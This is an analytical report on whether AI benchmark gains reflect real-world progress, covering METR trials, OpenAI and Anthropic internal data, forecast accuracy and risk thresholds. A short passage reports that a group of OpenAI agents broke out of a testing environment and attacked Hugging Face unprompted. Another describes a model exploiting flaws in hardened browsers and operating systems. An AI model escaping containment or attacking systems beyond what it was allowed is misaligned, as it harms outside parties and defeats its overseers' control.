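METR found in 2026 that project maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source program, would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. A solution can fix the reported bug but still duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions or cause problems that no test covers.

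If maintainers rejected half of every model's passing solutions, the rise on SWE-bench Verified from 33% in August 2024 to 94% in April 2026 would become a rise from about 17% to 47% in acceptable solutions. The acceptable share would still nearly triple. Progress would look slower only if maintainers rejected a growing share of newer models' work. This could happen if developers trained models to pass tests at the expense of everything else. The rejected share could also shrink, since better programmers usually write cleaner code.

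Half probably understates what models can contribute. On SWE-bench a model submits its solution once, while a human contributor usually gets comments and a chance to revise. Maintainers also reject some human work.

Human reviewers can also be too generous. In a note for METR (2026), a researcher describes going back in July to software that a model had built around the card game Slay the Spire. The researcher found moderate problems that they had missed when first scoring it, mostly ones that only close examination or an experienced player would catch. The researcher's impression is that models' work often looks good at first but worse on closer inspection, while first impressions of human work are more reliable. This is one person's experience, but it's a reason to be wary of success rates that depend on a user's quick verdict.

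### Do programmers get more done?

A more direct approach is to time people with and without AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The models were those of early 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that good benchmark scores did not guarantee faster work.

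METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Period | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers | from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
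| 47 new developers | from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

At face value, AI's effect on the returning developers' speed improved by about 45% between the trials, from a slowdown to a speed-up. But only ten developers returned, and both of the newer intervals are consistent with no effect.

METR doesn't trust the newer estimates much either, because the developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they were not submitting some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some people declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and developers that AI helps most, and METR thinks the results probably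 understate the benefit.

Task times were also hard to measure, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily tell how long either task took. Developers' own estimates wouldn't solve this, since METR's first trial had shown that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

In November 2026, METR piloted a design that avoids the selection problem by giving everyone the same task and access to AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

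That is a big difference for two models released four months apart, and it's the best evidence so far that better benchmark scores can mean better results for the person using the model. But the pilot used only one task, with a result that a computer can measure, which is the kind of work models do best. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

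The figure of 1.8 also depends on how the work progressed over the day. If people using Opus 4.6 made most of their gains in the first five hours and then got stuck, a slightly better model could have matched their final result hours earlier. If they were still improving steadily at the end, Fable 5's advantage was larger.

AI can also make people much faster without making their work much more valuable, for example if they use it to build ten reports that nobody reads. A survey by METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, defining value as what workers, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. Some developers in the second trial told METR that they chose different kinds of task when they had agents, so the time saved on any one task is a poor guide to the overall benefit.

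### What happens to the work that researchers hand over?

AI companies can observe how their own staff use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for two ranges of task length.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
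|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra can do work that takes a human about a week. In October, agents inside OpenAI still failed more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on those in METR's original set, which are easier to check, according to Newsroom America.

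Success still rose quickly, but better models may not be the whole reason. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. If agents succeed 80% of the time at one type of work and 25% of the time at another, moving a fifth of all tasks from the harder type to the easier one would raise the average by 11 percentage points without any improvement in the models. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

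An earlier instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was 35%, so the definition must mean that the system completes such tasks only some of the time. OpenAI also cautioned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity, since research has many possible bottlenecks.

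Those measures have risen very fast. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work in mid-August. By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, though the two figures may not be calculated in the same way. Both figures measure time, so eight hours an agent spends on a bad idea count as much as eight hours spent solving a problem. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce important pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

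Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. This share can rise faster than the model's ability, because a model that improves steadily can go from leading almost nothing to leading a great deal once it is good enough to trust. The increase also depended on staff deciding to use Claude this way, and some of the ratings behind the estimate came from Claude itself.

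### Epoch's staff work

Epoch AI, which has less of a stake in the answer, tested six models on real tasks from its own employees' work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard that Epoch sets for its staff, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This is strong evidence that a record on the index doesn't make a model a substitute for an Epoch employee. It doesn't show how fast models are approaching that standard, because a model that narrowly missed it and one that fell far short would both count as failures. Repeating the test on later models with a graded score would be more informative. Employees can also ask a colleague what a vague request means, and a model that can't may fail for reasons that have little to do with skill.

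Epoch has reached a similar conclusion about AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### Tasks that need judgment

Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics partly by training them on problems that a computer can mark. Such training is harder when nobody can define success precisely, or when the results take months to appear, as with the choice of a new research direction. If that explains the gap between tests and real work, models should do worst on tasks that depend on judgment.

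METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new AI evaluations. METR rated the best recent designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Yet METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so the bar was presumably lower than what METR would need for its own work.

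So models have improved even at work that no program can grade. How fast they have improved is unclear, because the difference between two verbal grades isn't a number, and nobody knows how many more steps up in grade a useful evaluation would require. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, Newsroom America reports. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones.

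METR had seen the same unevenness in June. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 did well on hard software tasks but, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In software development, the person who writes the task usually makes those choices, but a researcher has to make them before the task can be defined.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

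Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues most directly that the tests mislead. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compares these with the horizons that OpenAI's and Google's internal data imply. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

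The size of the gap depends on which benchmark figure Naam uses. The factor of 33 comes from comparing estimates for matching models. When he instead uses an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, the factor rises to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. The internal horizons are then about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve has two adjustable numbers, so the success rates for two task lengths are enough to determine it. Treating the tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long, and those of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, gives these horizons:

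| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, so his estimate of the level seems about right. It's less clear whether a 12-minute internal horizon measures the same thing as a benchmark horizon of many hours.

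One difference is whose working time sets a task's length. METR times contractors who are new to the code, and in the test by Kwa and colleagues, these contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's times are those of its own researchers, the October 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would be 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale. The top of that range is about one work week, the horizon METR found for GPT-6 Astra. This adjustment could account for a large part of the gap, but it rests on a handful of problems in METR's own code, so it can't show that the gap disappears.

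The standard of success differs as well. An agent taking METR's test has complete instructions and can finish without help. At OpenAI, a task counts as a success only if nobody steps in, so an agent that needs one clarification fails even if it does the rest itself. This is a sensible way to measure how much work agents can do unaided, but they would look better on a measure of how much human time they save.

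Some delegated tasks may also be impossible for anyone, for instance because the necessary data doesn't exist. Critics have raised this objection with Naam. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Removing those impossible tasks from the calculation would double the October 80% horizon, to about 33 minutes. If 20% or more were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less.

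The benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours is also uncertain, because most of METR's human times in that range are estimates. If Moss is right that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, correcting that alone would remove much of the gap, though Barry's corrections would widen it.

How researchers choose the tasks they delegate could bias the internal figures in either direction. They may keep for themselves the work they think agents can't do, which would make the agents look better than they are at research as a whole. Or they may do the easy jobs themselves because explaining them would take too long, which would make the agents look worse.

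### Is real work improving more slowly?

Even if all these differences explained the lower level, Naam could still be right that performance on real work is improving more slowly. Whether he is right depends mostly on the success rate used. OpenAI's 50% horizon seems to have doubled about every five months between March and October, not far from METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely moved.

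Both results come from the same four percentages. The odds of success nearly tripled on the shorter tasks and rose by a factor of about 3.6 on the longer ones. Because the longer tasks improved more, the fitted curve became flatter, which held the 80% horizon down even though agents improved on both. The 80% horizon, around 15 minutes, is also an extrapolation, because the shortest tasks behind these figures take two hours.

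Keeping the curve's slope the same in March and October avoids this effect. With the slope that fits GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the gains at OpenAI correspond to a doubling every three to four months. That matches METR's rate, but the change in OpenAI's task mix could have made the gains look larger than they were.

The gap at 50% has apparently been fairly stable. In early 2026, METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14 times as long as OpenAI's internal one in March. By autumn, the horizon for GPT-6 Astra was about 18 times as long as OpenAI's in October. These comparisons mix companies and sets of tasks, and the difference between 14 and 18 is well within the error. The gap also amounts to a delay of about 14 months, since OpenAI's internal horizon in October 2026 was about the same as METR's original estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025.

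Naam's case is stronger for work that has to be right almost every time. Someone who must check every result saves less time than the 50% horizon suggests, and if reliability on short tasks has stalled, many jobs will stay hard to hand over to AI. OpenAI could test for a stall by publishing success rates for tasks of 5, 15 and 30 minutes. Naam also wants Anthropic to release comparable data, because his comparison is weak evidence about Anthropic, whose models have often led the tests.

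### Flaws in real software

Security research offers a test that ordinary office work lacks, which is whether a model can find a flaw nobody has reported. The answer can't have been in its training data, and the software's maintainers can check whether the flaw is real.

Before its release in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while OpenAI was testing how well it could exploit known ones. OpenAI announced the finds itself and said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. A deliberate search of many programs might find far more, and the number would depend on how much computing OpenAI used. Such counts are therefore a poor basis for estimating how fast models are improving, even when maintainers confirm every flaw.

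ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen the flaws used in older benchmarks, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |

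Both models did far worse on the recent flaws. They may have already known about the older ones, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The newer results may also reflect a stricter standard, since OpenAI describes them as rates of arbitrary code execution, meaning the model could make the program run any code it chose. Whatever the reason, scores on the older test overstated how well the models would do on fresh software.

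Memorisation of old solutions did not exaggerate the difference between the two models. If it had, GPT-6 Astra's advantage should have shrunk on flaws that were only weeks or months old, but it succeeded on those about seven times as often as its predecessor. As with OpenAI's internal tasks, scores were much lower under more realistic conditions, but the improvement was at least as large. However, OpenAI built and ran this test, and it compares only two models.

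Experts also tested GPT-6 Astra on browsers and operating systems hardened against attack. They found that, without its usual safeguards, the model could use previously unknown flaws to run code in the browsers and gain greater privileges on the operating systems. These programs are closer to real targets than benchmark programs are. OpenAI didn't report how many attempts this took or how much the experts helped, so the result shows that the model can do it but not how reliably.

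AI agents have also attacked at least one live company. Kahn reports that weeks before the release of GPT-6 Astra, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some of its training in response. The incident shows that agents can act against real systems without anyone telling them to, but one unplanned attack isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

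None of these results measures how often a model could successfully attack an organisation whose security staff are trying to stop it. Besides finding and exploiting a flaw, the attacker has to avoid detection and keep going after the defenders close off a route, and AISI's ranges had no people responding to alerts. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they still have to write fixes and get them installed. An organisation that does this within a day faces less risk from the same model than one that takes six months.

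## How well have forecasts based on these trends done?

Most of the forecasts scored here underestimated progress, including all the cyber forecasts. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, where three separate forecasts were too high. These comparisons only check whether forecasters predicted test scores, which may not reflect performance on real work.

### Three ways to extend a trend

The simplest method is to assume that the time horizon will keep doubling at the same rate. If it is H today and doubles every T months, it will be H × 2^(m/T) after m months. The forecast depends heavily on which T the forecaster chooses.

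A pass rate can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100%, so forecasters fit an S-curve to it. This assumes the odds of success grow by the same factor every month. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 33% in August 2024 to 64% in early April 2025, so the odds rose from about 0.5 to 1.8, an increase by a factor of 3.6 in eight months. Nine more months at that rate would give odds of about 7.5, or a score of 88%, by January 2026. The method also assumes a perfect score is possible, which is wrong if some tasks are faulty.

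A third method predicts a general measure of ability first and then converts it into a benchmark score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried two such measures in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Elo is a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer, and PC-1 is a single number that captures most of what a model's scores on different benchmarks have in common. They fitted a straight line from release date to the general measure, then an S-curve from that measure to the benchmark score. This assumes that general ability grows steadily and that its relationship to benchmark scores will be the same for future models as for past ones. The advantage is that the S-curve can use data from every model, including the many that never set a record.

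Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods by fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. For the best models, predictions made directly from the release date typically missed by 12.5 percentage points. Predicting Elo first, then the score from Elo, reduced the error to 9.5 points, and using PC-1 instead of Elo reduced it to 8.2. But none of the six benchmarks in this check involved agents, and some of the periods were only two months long, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method predicts agents' scores a year ahead.

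### Too high on SWE-bench, too low on Cybench

Pimpale and colleagues then used Elo to forecast the scores agents would reach in January 2026. Their cautious forecast used 17 models in one simple scaffold, and a second forecast included the best published results. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

By the end of 2025, the best scores were 81% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on Cybench. The cautious forecasts of 54% and 55% were far too low. The forecasts that included the best published results were 87% and 66%, which was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench.

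The 421 people the AI Digest surveyed around the end of 2024 made almost the same two errors. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Many of them expected AI to be able to outperform people at every task by 2030, so general skepticism about AI probably doesn't explain why their Cybench forecast was too low.

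Some of them thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others misjudged companies' behaviour rather than AI capability, expecting developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Even Pimpale and colleagues' higher forecast started from weak scores because, as they noted, developers had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench than on SWE-bench. They also warned that their method did not account for reasoning models. Both misses may be slightly smaller than they appear, because the 82% comes from Anthropic's subset of the tasks.

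The overestimates on SWE-bench Verified may have more to do with faulty tasks in the benchmark. By OpenAI's count of these tasks, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and both forecasts were higher than that. Epoch AI doubts this explanation because other analyses put the share of faulty tasks at 5% to 10%. Claude Mythos Preview also scored 94% in April 2026, so 84% was not a firm limit.

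The errors look different when measured in time. Pimpale and colleagues expected SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, and it did so only about a month later. They expected Cybench to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed that score in February.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might become superhuman. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median estimates were somewhat later than the scenario's timeline.

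The AI 2027 scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the best model reached 74.5%.

The scenario's accuracy on time horizons depends on which predicted curve is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the underlying model.

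That trajectory gets much steeper, however, reaching an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company data used an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1. Reaching 120 hours four months later would take more than two doublings, but at METR's latest rate, the horizon would double only a little more than once. The forecast was on pace in 2025 but will therefore probably be too high for 2026.

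### Cotra's 24 hours

Within months, progress was faster than METR's original doubling time of 212 days predicted. Doubling at that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour in February 2025 would give about 2 hours 20 minutes by November, but Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, forecast how long the 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) gives her reasoning. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Recent doublings seemed faster, but she wasn't sure this would last, so she raised her median only to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would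 be more than about 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. More than half of the doublings Cotra had expected by December had apparently happened by February. She didn't take that estimate literally, but the model could solve most of METR's long tasks at least sometimes, and agents outside METR's tests had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of progress, agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. In March, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

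Her mistake was mostly in choosing which period of past data to extrapolate from. The table starts from Opus 4.5's corrected horizon of 4 hours 53 minutes and applies three of METR's doubling times.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 112 hours |

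Cotra's January median was close to the first row, the top of her range matched the second, and her revised guess is close to the third. METR published the two faster rates about two weeks after her original forecast.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a work week on METR's new tasks, well above Cotra's January median. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 85 hours by the end of December, so her revised guess could be slightly too high. Both comparisons are rough because METR changed its task set.

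Cotra also began to doubt that time horizons would remain useful. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project can often be split into parts. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate with each other, they might manage much longer projects without becoming more capable. One of her colleagues therefore suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. If he is right, METR's horizons could soon start growing faster than exponentially, and a forecast that extended the old trend would be too low even if models improved at a steady rate.

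In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains why his own forecasts were too low. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. On LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, most people expected models to reach an 80% METR horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April.

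### AISI's cyber lines

AISI's trend lines for cyber tasks were out of date even sooner. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and in February it estimated 4.7 months. Extended from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon, the first trend reaches about 30 minutes by April 2026 and the second about 40 minutes. Mythos Preview then passed all of AISI's longest tasks. If its horizon were eight hours, it would be about three and a half doublings above the faster trend, or about 17 months ahead of it.

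The true error was probably smaller, since the model was only about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. The miss on the February trend line is harder to excuse than the other miss, because it came after only two months and AISI had given eight months only as an upper bound on the doubling time.

### The scores

The table lists the forecasts from oldest to newest. The METR and AISI rows extend published trend lines, which neither organisation offered as a firm prediction. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

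| Forecast | Made | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified at 88% by end of 2025 | around end of 2024 | 81% | too high |
| AI Digest survey: Cybench at 62% by end of 2025 | around end of 2024 | 82% | too low |
| AI Digest survey: RE-Bench at 1.1 by end of 2025 | around end of 2024 | 1.13 | about right |
| Pimpale and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified at 87% in January 2026 | February 2025 | 81% | too high |
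| Pimpale and colleagues: Cybench at 66% in January 2026 | February 2025 | 82% | too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues: RE-Bench at 0.73 in January 2026 | February 2025 | 1.13 | too low |
| METR's 212-day line: 50% horizon of 2 h 20 min in November 2025 | March 2025 | 4 h 49 min | too low |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025 | April 2025 | 74.5% | too high |
| *AI 2027*: published graph of 80% horizons | April 2025 | 0.66 times the predicted pace in 2025 | too high |
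| LEAP panel: 80% horizon of 3 h by end of 2026 | August 2025 or later | reached in April 2026 | too low |
| AISI's 8-month line: 80% cyber horizon of 30 min in April 2026 | November 2025 | all tasks of 8 h or more solved | too low |
| Cotra: 50% horizon of 24 h by end of 2026 | January 2026 | about a work week by September | too low |
| AISI's 4.7-month line: 80% cyber horizon of 40 min in April 2026 | February 2026 | all tasks of 8 h or more solved | too low |
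| Cotra: 50% horizon above 100 h by end of 2026 | March 2026 | not yet known | – |

### Is there a pattern in the errors?

All four cyber forecasts were too low, while the coding forecasts missed in both directions. The difference may be due more to SWE-bench Verified than to coding in general. Apart from forecasts for that benchmark, the only overestimate is the faulty graph in *AI 2027*, and forecasters were far too low on at least one other coding test, LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd predicted that models would score 23% on it by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but they had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

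An error in the doubling time makes a forecast less accurate the further ahead it looks. If a forecaster assumes seven months and the true figure is 3.6, the predicted horizon will be too short by a factor of 1.8 after six months, three after one year, and nine after two years. The six-month error is within the usual error for a single model, so a forecast can look fine for half a year even if its rate is badly wrong. Among much longer forecasts, the clearest failure is in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one.

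Some forecasts of AI's real-world effects have been too low and others too high. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. On the other hand, the newsletter Second Thoughts points out that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, AI had sped up research by only 17% as much as *AI 2027* predicted. The project says this was mainly because it had overestimated the starting level. Survey respondents also expected more public concern about AI than there was. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

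These patterns rest on very little evidence. The 13 scored rows come from seven sources, and Claude Opus 4.5 alone settled five of the rows. If Anthropic had released that model two months later, the forecasts for Cybench would have looked better and those for SWE-bench Verified worse. Most of the underestimates also share a cause, which is that forecasters gave too little weight to the faster progress after 2024, so these errors are closer to one repeated mistake than to eight separate ones.

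The result also depends on which questions forecasters choose. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions that the AI Futures Project graded were about computing power. Across all 15, progress in 2025 averaged 75% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. Giving each category equal weight lowered the figure to about 65%, which the project considers the better summary. A new assessment in August 2026 put the figure at 70% to 90%.

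The type of task can matter even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecast that horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check would be about four times METR's, when the actual figure was around 20 times. A forecast that was accurate for METR's tasks could therefore still be off by a factor of five for these.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027

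The AI Futures Project's forecasts became later during 2025, then earlier again. One milestone it forecasts is an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

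That update also added methods that don't use time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. One new method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

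METR's report on Anthropic in November overturned the August forecasts. The project calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Under even its most aggressive August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

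They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
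| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain rapid progress | during 2027 |
| The August model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but several of the methods depend on METR's findings or other data from Anthropic, so an error in either could shift many of the dates at once. The February date becomes later if the runs must also match an estimate of the speed-up in May.

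*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the inputs. AI contributed less to the faster progress if Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, and staff may overstate how much AI helps them. A sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. Tadepalli estimates a speed-up of only about 1.3 times from OpenAI researchers' answers about what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. He adds that METR's evidence concerns AI research, and that automating other work may require data from outside that field.

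In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume no substantial slowdown, so if developers do slow down substantially, a missed date won't show whether the forecasters were wrong.

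## What does the pace say about when dangerous capabilities will arrive?

OpenAI judged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity, so by OpenAI's definition one dangerous capability has already arrived. Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on the progress it expected rather than on anything its current models had done. A growth rate can help forecasters estimate when other dangerous capabilities will arrive, but only if they know how far today's models are from the threshold, which is usually the least certain part of the calculation.

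### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

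| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes limits on the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

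"Hardened" targets are ones whose owners have strengthened them against attack.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and sabotage by AI systems, but none specifically for cyberattacks. Anthropic reaches the research threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the best rate it has sustained without much help from AI, and automated research is a plausible cause.

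Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 because readers could have taken "doubling" to refer to researchers' productivity instead of overall progress. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double overall progress.

### How OpenAI decided that a model was Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In July, it rated all three GPT-5.6 models High but not Critical, because in its tests they couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. GPT-6 Astra was the first model it rated Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra got the same rating in November.

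No single test score settled whether dangerous capabilities had arrived. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of why the company distrusted the model's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled.

OpenAI's experts also had the model attack a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. The model compromised the browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to compromise the official release. It also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

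One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. The security company Irregular, which tested the same model for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Someone who read the definition strictly could therefore have rated GPT-6 Astra as High rather than Critical. OpenAI took the more cautious reading. Constantin reports that AISI later said the Zero Energy results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models.

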